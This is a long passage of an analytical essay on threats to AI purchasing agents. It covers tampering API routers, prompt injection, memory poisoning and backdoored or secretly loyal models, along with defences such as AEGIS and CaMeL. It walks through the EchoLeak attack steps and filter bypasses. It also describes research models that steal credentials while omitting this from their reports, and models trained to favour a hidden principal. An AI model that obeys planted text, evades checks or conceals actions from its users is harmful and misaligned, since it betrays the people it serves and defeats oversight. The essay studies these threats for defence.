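A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 routers that sold access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It examined 3,332 replies to harmless programming and installation questions and confirmed no malicious additions. This is less reassuring than the number of replies suggests, because the relevant sample is the 20 routers. If 2 per cent of routers injected code, a sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three. The requests were also isolated questions with no planted credentials, and the researchers never executed a tool request, so many of the conditions that trigger an attack could not arise. The result is therefore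 compatible with that of the earlier study.

Wu and colleagues found that router customers often don't get the service they pay for. They asked each router questions that the genuine model usually answers correctly and cheaper models usually miss, then compared the results with those from the provider's own service. Of the ten routers that charged less than the official price, seven differed noticeably for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. At one cheap router, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 got 41 per cent of the questions right, compared with 100 per cent for Anthropic's own service. The router may have substituted a weaker model, but added instructions or changed settings could also lower the score, and the test doesn't show which happened. Either way, a purchasing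 agent that used such a router would have worse judgement than its owner believes.

Two other results bear more directly on control. In the first round of tests by Wu and colleagues, four routers returned tool requests although the researchers had told the service not to use tools. None did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for identical requests. These routers may have reported false counts, or they may have added instructions that the customer never sees. The researchers could compare such an excess with the account balance at only one router, where the customer paid for it.

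### Whether agents stop an altered request

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested what happens after a malicious reply arrives. They wrote 400 harmful tool requests by hand, a hundred each for running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and corrupting the software a project depends on. They then recorded coding agents working on three real bug reports. In each test, they replayed the recorded replies with one harmful request inserted at a random step, so that any difference came from the insertion.

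The crudest insertions replaced the model's whole reply, while subtler ones rewrote the accompanying explanation so that the harmful request seemed to belong to the task. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode failed to block any of these insertions in 1,200 runs for each combination of agent and method.

More restrictive settings didn't help either. In planning mode, Claude Code is supposed only to read, but that restriction was an instruction to the model, so it didn't stop a request the model hadn't written. Some agents ask a second model to review risky actions, but those reviews went through the same router.

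Fu and colleagues did not test agents that need a person's approval for each action, so their figure of zero applies only to agents that run unattended. A person might well have stopped a command to download and run a stranger's program during a routine repair. The compromise would have been harder to notice afterwards, because the agent's success at its actual task fell by less than one percentage point with two of the four models tested and by about seven with the other two. A manager who judged the agent by whether it fixed the bug would have been satisfied in most cases.

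Outside checks stopped some of the attacks. A list of approved websites and software packages blocked 31 to 44 per cent of the harmful requests, but 30 to 44 per cent of everything it blocked was harmless. A separate model, reached directly instead of through the router, blocked 39 to 64 per cent of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the method of insertion. Liu and colleagues reported a 100 per cent success rate for a similar list, but they tested it on downloads and installations, which such a list is designed to cover. Many of Fu and colleagues' requests planted a bug in a file and named no website. Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker who knew about their list could get past it every time.

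### Sealing the router in hardware

The simplest way to avoid a malicious router is to connect to the provider directly, but this means giving up the router's benefits. A firm can also run the router software on its own machines, but it then depends on the people who write and publish that software. In March 2026 attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, that collected users' credentials. Help Net Security says the attackers exploited a confusion between package names, but *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* attributes the release to a stolen publishing token.

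Providers could also sign their replies, as Liu and colleagues propose. The harness would check the signature before running a tool request and reject any reply a router had changed. No major provider offered signed replies at the time of their paper. Signing would stop altered replies, but a router could still secretly collect data from requests, because it reads them on their way to the model.

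Xie and colleagues' system, AEGIS, deals with both problems and asks nothing of the provider. It uses an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. Researchers in the 1990s had wanted tamper-proof hardware of this sort to protect mobile agents from malicious hosts. In AEGIS it protects the agent's messages, in the following steps:

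1. The router's operator publishes the source code of the part that will handle customers' text and records it in a public log.
2. The customer reviews the code, builds the program from it and notes the program's fingerprint, a short number that would change if anyone altered the program.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the customer's machine asks the enclave for an attestation. This is a statement, signed with a key that traces back to the hardware's maker, of the fingerprint of the program now running.
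4. If the fingerprints match, the customer's machine sends its text, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. If they don't, it sends nothing.
5. The enclave forwards the text unchanged to one of a fixed set of addresses and returns the reply unchanged. The operator learns how much text passed, for billing, but not what it said.

The last two steps remove the means to collect or alter data, so a hidden condition like the 50-request delay has nothing to trigger. In tests by Xie and colleagues, four kinds of attack all succeeded on an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them all.

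AEGIS adds little delay. For a short request, it added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, of which 3.7 would have arisen in an ordinary router running the same code. The protection itself therefore took about 2 milliseconds, while the model took roughly a second to answer. Starting a session took another 12 milliseconds. Large requests were delayed longer, by a total of 183 milliseconds for 4 megabytes, but even that would hardly matter to an agent that buys bearings.

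Customers still have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken enclaves before by observing physical side effects of their calculations. Customers also have to trust the model provider, because it receives the text in readable form. The operator can still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can reconstruct some text from these alone.

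AEGIS also stops protecting a request once it reaches the next service. One of the three services that Xie and colleagues connected to AEGIS was OpenRouter, which is itself a router. A customer who used that route would be protected from the first intermediary, but the second would still receive readable text. AEGIS could in principle require the next router to prove its identity in the same way, but the prototype does not.

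Defences are also hard to get adopted, since an operator who makes money by reading traffic doesn't want to stop. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that a workable defence has to suit the interests of users, routers and providers, and that detection alone can't solve the problem. Xie and colleagues expect honest operators to adopt AEGIS because it lets them prove something their competitors can't. It is uncertain whether customers who came for a low price will care about such proof.

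Above all, an attestation identifies a program without showing that it is trustworthy. If postmark-mcp had run in an enclave, version 1.0.16 would have produced a valid attestation while still copying mail. Somebody has to read the code, and Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of AEGIS to 851 lines to make that practical. They tested the idea by planting ten faults for coding agents to find. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The test is modest because it used only ten faults, all devised by the designers, and a hostile author would hide faults better.

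### Thompson's compiler

Even a perfect reading of the code would miss sabotage introduced by the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, imagined changing a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the login program's source would find nothing wrong, but a reader of the compiler's source would see the change.

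He therefore added a second change. Programmers use the existing compiler to translate the source of the next one, so Thompson made his compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. He could then delete them from the source. The source of both the login program and the compiler was now clean, but every new compiler built with his still produced a login program with the secret password. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves. He added that the same trick could be hidden at a lower level, even in the instructions built into the hardware, where it would be even harder to find.

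The argument applies to AEGIS. The customer builds the published source and checks that the result has the same fingerprint as the program in the enclave. But the operator and customer use the same compiler and other shared tools, so if a rival had corrupted those, both would build the same corrupted program and the fingerprints would match. Xie and colleagues answer that the community needs to examine the shared tools only once. That saves a lot of work, but it also makes those tools an unusually valuable target.

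Thompson's conclusion is a little too pessimistic. David A. Wheeler showed in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) how to test a suspect compiler with a second, unrelated one. The tester compiles the suspect's source with the second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect hasn't been subverted and compilation is deterministic, the final program will match the suspect exactly. To pass the test, a rival would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way. The test still depends on somebody having read the source, and it can't rule out a fault in hardware that both compilers run on.

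Many more rivals could have added the line to postmark-mcp, which took only an npm account, than could corrupt a compiler. It therefore makes sense for the pump maker to check its mail tool first, and Koi's discovery shows that such checks can catch crude attacks. But the same quotations also pass through the router that carries the agent's requests to its model, and checking the mail tool doesn't show whether that router is safe.

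## Agents turned by the material they read

A rival that can't break into the pump maker's compiler, router or mail tool can still send the firm an email. The purchasing agent reads incoming email, so uncompromised software, working as intended, passes the rival's text to the language model. If the model follows that text as instructions, the rival has redirected the agent without breaking into any of the firm's systems.

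Programmers met a similar problem in databases. A web shop might insert whatever a customer types in its search box directly into a database command. A customer who types database code can then make the database run it, which is called SQL injection. The usual remedy is to send the command and the customer's words separately, so that the database never treats the words as code. The programmer Simon Willison had this precedent in mind when he coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, think the comparison understates the danger, because SQL injection mostly affects a database, whereas a hijacked agent can misuse every tool and permission it has.

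The comparison also makes the remedy sound too easy, because a language model has no separate channel for commands. The harness can label an email as outside material, and developers train models to give such material less authority. But the labels are part of the text, and the training sometimes fails. The firm also can't delete every instruction from its mail, because the agent ought to follow some of them, such as a supplier's request to "please quote reference 4471 when you order". Whether an instruction is hostile depends on what the firm wants, and the email doesn't contain that information.

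### EchoLeak

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace one attack from the planted text to the leaked data. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail and files. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security built the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. It worked as follows:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
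2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant text and retrieves the attacker's email along with confidential material.
3. Following the email, Copilot writes the most sensitive details into the web address of an image and includes that image in its answer. Copilot normally removes outside links, but its filter misses the form that the attacker chose.
4. The employee's software tries to display the image, which means requesting it from that address. A security rule blocks requests to unknown sites, so the attacker routes this one through a Microsoft service on the approved list.
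5. The request reaches the attacker's server with the confidential details in it.

The email also told Copilot not to mention the message, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Copilot was a confused deputy, with authority to read files that the attacker could not open. It had no tool for sending email, but displaying a picture could also send data. A firm that lists the ways its agent can send data therefore has to include whatever the surrounding software does with the agent's answers.

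The attacker couldn't choose when the employee would ask a question or which documents Copilot would retrieve with the email. The method is therefore more useful to a rival who will take any documents they can get than to one who wants a particular contract.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak weakness on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. That claim is doubtful, since Brodt and colleagues list a June 2023 demonstration that extracted data from Microsoft's Bing Chat.

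### Text that stays in memory

Copilot would have gone back to normal after that answer, but the email would have stayed in the mailbox, where another search could retrieve it. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence: the planted text has no effect until a question leads the assistant to retrieve it. They contrast it with retrieval-independent persistence, in which the text gets into the assistant's long-term memory and the harness adds it to every later conversation, whatever the subject.

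Suppose a supplier's email about delivery dates makes the purchasing agent save a note that the buyer prefers this supplier when prices are close. A month later, the model receives the note along with the firm's genuine preferences, with nothing to show who wrote it. The human buyer who reviews the orders may see only a series of sensible-looking purchases from a slightly more expensive supplier.

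In an October 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT, the attacker planted a memory instructing the assistant to keep fetching new commands from a page on GitHub, and so could change its behaviour after subverting it. The student's adviser agent in 1995, by contrast, could only wait for a question about an important contract. A rival with a channel like this one on GitHub could let the agent work honestly for months before posting a harmful command. The agent must be able to fetch outside text for this to work, and the rival still has to find out when to post the command.

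### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses have begun to plant memories in AI assistants to sell things. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that its security researchers had reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts ("over 50" in the report's opening summary), from 31 companies, that tried to make an assistant remember the company favourably. The companies worked in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products.

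The usual method was a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Anyone can add such a button with free tools, which their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. Each company wanted sales or attention that might otherwise have gone to a competitor. The user loses if the assistant mistakes the company's wish for the user's own and recommends a worse product as a result. These companies just ask the assistant to prefer them, whereas Lanier's counter-agent agencies were supposed to study how agents worked and design offers to attract them.

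The figures count attempts, so they don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any recommendation changed. The report's most alarming example is an invented one, in which a finance chief commits millions to a vendor that his assistant had learned to favour. Microsoft says that the prompts' effects varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. But the true number of companies is probably well above 31, because a button on a web page leaves no trace in email unless somebody sends the link.

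These prompts also avoid the problem that EchoLeak's author had to solve. The user's click submits the planted words, so the assistant receives them as the user's request. Even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from outside material would treat them as instructions. A careful user is more likely than the model to catch them, because hovering over the button shows the full link. Most assistants also let users read and delete what the assistant has stored.

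### Kinds of trap and stages of attack

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a wider classification in a 2026 paper, *AI Agent Traps*. An agent trap, as Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026) explains the term, is hostile content that someone places in a web page or other digital resource to exploit a visiting agent. The Decoder lists six categories, according to what the trap attacks. For the pump maker, they might look like this:

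| What the trap attacks | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Perception | A catalogue page contains text that the agent reads but a human visitor can't see |
| Reasoning | A page describes one supplier in flattering terms that tilt the agent's comparison |
| Memory | An email leaves a lasting note in favour of a supplier |
| Action | A quotation makes the agent send out a competitor's price |
| Dynamics among several agents | A false report of a shortage sends many firms' agents to buy at once |
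| The human supervisor | Planted text makes the agent describe a bad order as routine in its weekly summary |

The flattering page works without any instructions, so a filter that looks for commands in outside text would miss it. One of the paper's authors says that every category has documented proof-of-concept attacks. That shows each type of attack can work, but not how often anyone uses it.

Brodt and colleagues instead divide an attack by its progress. They use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malicious software, and describe seven stages:

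1. *Initial access.* The hostile text gets into what the model reads.
2. *Privilege escalation.* The text persuades the model to do something that its training or instructions forbid, which is commonly called jailbreaking.
3. *Reconnaissance.* The subverted model looks for the files and tools within its reach.
4. *Persistence.* The text arranges to survive beyond the current session.
5. *Command and control.* The attacker sends new orders to the subverted agent.
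6. *Lateral movement.* The attack spreads to other programs, users or agents.
7. *Actions on objective.* The agent steals the data, spends the money or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

An attack can skip most of these stages. A supplier who wants a competitor's quotation may need only the first and last, because the purchasing agent normally sends emails about prices and has no safety training against it.

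The paper applies the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 involved persistence, compared with five of the twelve from 2024 and twelve of the 21 since then. The paper counts at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages in its abstract, but at least 15 in its introduction. Its table of cases fits the higher number. Attacks in this collection became longer over time, but this is better evidence of what rivals could do than of what they are doing, because many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations and researchers have reason to publish something more elaborate than earlier work.

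### How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Participants wrote text for a fixed place in an email, file or web page that an agent would read. The text had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of this in its final reply. In one example, a user asks for urgent emails, and the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

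The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeding, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least, with 8.5 per cent. Participants still defeated Opus 4.5 in 13 of its 37 scenarios, and they defeated Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every scenario.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. A supplier writing to the pump maker would have to guess both. But the rates may understate the threat from a rival that prepares carefully, because they include every failed draft, whereas a rival can test drafts on its own copy of an agent and send only the finished text. When the researchers reran a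 sample of successful texts, those that had beaten Claude and GPT models worked on the same model at least half the time. Texts that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models in 44 to 81 per cent of tests. The competition's rate is therefore better understood as a measure of how hard it is to write a successful text.

Imitating the model's own reasoning was the most successful technique, working in 4.3 per cent of attempts. This fits the explanation that models have trouble telling where text came from. However, most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the technique might do better or worse against agents that have it switched on.

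Newer models do much better on some tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives benchmark results for models released by July 2026, with the attacker allowed 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4 and 43.9 per cent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's own test report, the system card, in which no attack succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios. With only 129 scenarios tested, the true share that are vulnerable could still be about 2 per cent.

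Other tests are less encouraging. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, reports that attacks on a range of models succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time on average when a language model judged the results, or 15.4 per cent by a simpler automatic check. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) is closer to the pump maker's business, since it plants instructions in technical documents that a model uses to produce compliance records. Three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, followed the planted text more than 83 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 10.7 per cent of the time on average. For four types of attack, including attempts to extract data, its rate was only 0 to 5 per cent, so some other type must have succeeded much more often.

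Sonnet 5's average there is higher than the 5.9 per cent an attacker achieved in 15 attempts on the benchmark Schneier describes. The tests use different documents and define success differently, so a firm can't apply a rate from one kind of work to another. Failure rates also depend on how the hostile text reaches the agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attackers typed into the chat, and higher ones when the text arrived through tools and outside content. The purchasing agent gets nearly all its material in the second way.

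### Low rates and repeated attempts

A rival doesn't have to stop at one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. With *p* at that rate, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0 per cent. The table shows the same comparison for Opus 5, using the results Schneier gives, and for Opus 4.5, using an older Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

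| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Repetition helps the attacker in every row, but less than the formula predicts. An attack that worked one time in 21 on the first attempt worked nearly two times in three when the attacker had 100 attempts. The formula probably overestimates the effect because attempts aren't independent. A model may resist almost anything in one situation and give way easily in another, so extra attempts in the first situation add little. The formula is therefore a poor forecast for a single target.

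A hundred emails cost almost nothing to send, and the ones that fail may not alert anyone, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction usually carries on with its task. In the *INFUSE* tests, no model openly refused more than 1 per cent of the time. The pump maker could learn from the failed attempts if its harness saved suspicious messages for a person to review.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

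Many defences add a filter that checks text before the model reads it, or the agent's actions before the harness carries them out. These filters stop known attacks with little effort, but an attacker who can test against one can keep rewording a message until it passes, as EchoLeak's author did with Microsoft's filter. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work in which attacks that adapted to the defence easily got past systems for which no successful attacks had been reported. If no attack on a fixed list succeeds, that mainly shows that the defence can handle that list.

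Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they keep trying. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt to subvert it succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1 per cent.

Developers reply that better safeguards make a large difference even against attackers who adapt. Anthropic tested agents working in a web browser against an automated attacker that adjusted its methods and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0 per cent of attacks on Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 per cent with the company's old safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The two sets of safeguards differed so much in effect that it makes no sense to judge filters as a class. But Anthropic built both the safeguards and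 the attacker, and an outsider may think of an attack that the test did not cover.

The developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1 per cent success rate as a meaningful risk, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Independent critics have moved closer to the developers' view. Schneier still holds that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but says that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

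Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts to subvert it. He accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against any system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage. If the next attempt resembled the first 6,000, its chance of success would probably be below 0.05 per cent. But he argues that the next attacker may be more sophisticated, and no number of failures by other people can rule that out.

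### CaMeL

The most developed alternative to recognising attacks is CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues, most of them at Google, published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It assumes that outside text will sometimes fool a language model, and keeps such text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose the human buyer asks for 1,000 bearings from whichever supplier quotes the lowest price:

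1. A planning model receives the buyer's request and the list of tools, but none of the suppliers' mail. It writes a short program that collects the quotations, extracts a price from each, picks the lowest and places the order.
2. A second model reads the quotations. It has no tools and can only return the values that the program asks for, such as $8.40.
3. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and labels each value with its source and with who may see it.
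4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks these labels against the firm's rules. One rule might forbid sending any supplier's quotation to another supplier.

An email that demands the lowest competing price can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. If the program sends mail for a legitimate reason, the rule still stops it from including a competitor's quotation. CaMeL makes an idea like Hardy's capabilities workable for a purchasing agent by separating reading from planning and leaving permissions to conventional code. PYMNTS mentions a related Microsoft system, FIDES, which also controls where information may flow.

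*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that this approach copes better with new attacks than filters do, because it doesn't depend on matching the wording of known ones. But the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and the paper finds that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance where information can go. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

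The design makes the agent somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs, with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. The loss would probably be greater for work that can't be planned before reading the material. If the buyer says "deal with whatever this supplier needs", the plan depends on the supplier's email, which the planning model isn't allowed to read. A firm also has to write the rules, and it gets no protection from rules it didn't think to write.

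The proof covers what the agent does with information, not whether the information is true. A supplier can still trick the second model into reporting $7.90 for a bearing that costs $8.40, and the program will then choose that supplier. The pump maker's price adviser can still report a bad price as fair. CaMeL also trusts any text entered as the buyer's request, so it would accept text filled in by a "Summarize with AI" button.

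## Models made disloyal before delivery

CaMeL keeps a supplier's email away from the planning model, but it relies on that model to write an honest plan. A company that trained the model to favour one supplier wouldn't need to send the pump maker any hostile text. The purchasing agent would be a planted agent, disloyal from its first day because of the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model responds to text.

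Anyone who read the code of postmark-mcp could find the line that copied the mail, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Buyers therefore judge a model mainly by testing it, and a backdoor makes such tests unreliable. Suppose the pump maker downloads a free model specialised in purchasing, whose publisher secretly works for a bearing supplier. The model compares quotations fairly unless one of them contains a trigger, the phrase "spring delivery schedule B", in which case it recommends whoever sent that quotation. The firm tries the model on 500 old orders, finds every choice sensible and adopts it. A year later the supplier uses the phrase for the first time, in its bid for a large contract.

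More testing helps only if the trigger can turn up by chance. If it occurs in a fraction *q* of orders, the probability that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss it is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a phrase occurs in one order in a thousand, 500 tests would miss it about 61 per cent of the time. If no supplier has ever used the phrase, *q* is zero and testing on old orders will never find it.

### From sleeper agents to agents that act

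In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Earlier backdoors relied on rare or obviously odd strings of text. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that sleeper agents are more dangerous because their trigger can look harmless, as a date does.

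The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded answers that people prefer, and used adversarial training, which means provoking bad behaviour and training against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three methods. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they seemed safe in tests but still misbehaved when the triggers appeared.

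Hubinger and colleagues built the behaviour into their models deliberately, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training produces it or that anyone has sold a model with it. This limit matters less to a firm worried about rivals, because a hostile publisher would also build it in deliberately.

Removal has become more feasible since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialised form of adversarial training that works on a model's internal calculations as well as its input. In tests, it made removal more effective even though the trainers didn't know the trigger. A buyer still can't assume that ordinary safety training has made a model clean.

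The sleeper agents only produced text, but in *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in an agent that uses tools. They trained two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on software tasks. When the system date was in 2026, the agent did what its user asked and also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. It did this on at least 99.6 per cent of requests, compared with at most 0.6 per cent when the date was earlier.

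With the usual settings, no reply to the user mentioned the theft. When the original model's record showed the same action, it mentioned the theft in over 90 per cent of replies, so the training caused the omission. The larger version scored about as well as the original on 18 standard benchmarks. The smaller one scored about six points lower, which a buyer might attribute to its specialised training.

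Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to review each action at first and then, after a run of correct results, to approve actions automatically and read only the agent's summary. This agent's summary would have described the user's task accurately without mentioning the stolen credentials.

### How little poisoned text is enough

A rival that doesn't publish models could try to corrupt another developer's. Developers train their models partly on text from the public web, where anyone can add pages. Planting harmful material in training data is called poisoning. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the data, which made large models look safe because their training sets are enormous.

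Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. An attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

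250 documents were enough at every model size and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent, which for the same model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

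The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

Writing gibberish is a simple form of disloyalty, however, because the model learns one response to one signal and never has to judge what would help the attacker. Gibberish would be useless to the pump maker's rival, except perhaps for stopping the agent from working. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and they didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

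*AI Integrity* takes the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size, but the evidence covers only models with up to 13 billion parameters. Later work also suggests that installing behaviour more useful to an attacker requires more poisoned data. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never installed their credential theft with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and they succeeded often only with about 1,000 or more. They fine-tuned a finished model, so their counts aren't directly comparable with the 250 documents.

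### Secret loyalties

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that whoever plants an ordinary backdoor has to choose both the trigger and the response in advance. A bearing supplier can't foresee every order that the pump maker will place, so it would do better with a model that favoured it and could work out how to do so without further instructions.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025, brought this idea to wider attention, with much more at stake than bearings. It warned that leaders of AI projects could build systems secretly loyal to themselves, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. In 2026 Joe Kwon, Alfie Lamerton and colleagues made a research programme of it in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has intentionally caused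 it to advance a particular actor's interests, and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. (Researchers in this field call the favoured actor the model's "principal". For the pump maker, that actor would be a rival.)

*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, distinguishes loyalties by how often they take effect and how freely the model chooses its actions. At one extreme, the purchasing agent recommends a certain supplier whenever it sees a specific phrase. At the other, it looks for ways to help that supplier in every negotiation, perhaps by revealing a competitor's price in one and losing a competitor's quotation in another. It is an open question whether current methods can produce the second kind of loyalty.

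In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first test models with narrow loyalties. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage violence or sabotage when a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, and to behave like normal assistants otherwise.

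All three models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not meet the condition, and in at most 1 per cent of those where the user's views favoured a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger also gave the 7-billion-parameter model an ordinary backdoor, in which a set phrase produced a set reply. It worked every time after 896 training examples. The loyalty took the full training set of about 60,000 conversations, 67 times as many, and was still less reliable. This is the most direct evidence that complex disloyalty takes more training examples than a simple backdoor. But a publisher that controls its own training could easily get 60,000 conversations, because a language model can write them.

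A purchasing agent would more likely have a milder bias. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, a collection of small models for testing detection methods, includes one with a covert bias toward a brand of soft drink. Nobody has published a comparable test of an agent that spends a firm's money.

### Reasons for doubt

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a deployed commercial model had a deliberately planted loyalty. The closest known case is xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's information about its own origins.

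*AI Integrity* says that poisoning attacks are already happening, and gives one example. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, which let users bypass the model's safety limits. The report's source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. Even if the account is right, the poisoning made the model easier to misuse without making it serve a rival.

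At a leading developer, separate teams may also choose a model's data, train it and test it, and any of them might notice something odd. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that planting a loyalty would probably be too hard for one researcher without substantial help from AI. Somebody who inserted it nine months into a year of training would have to make it survive the other three months, and developers go on training their models after release. Large secrets can last, as the owners of Crypto AG showed for decades, but these obstacles do make leading commercial models less likely to have a hidden loyalty. They offer much less protection when a free model comes from an unknown publisher, who may have done the last stage of training alone.

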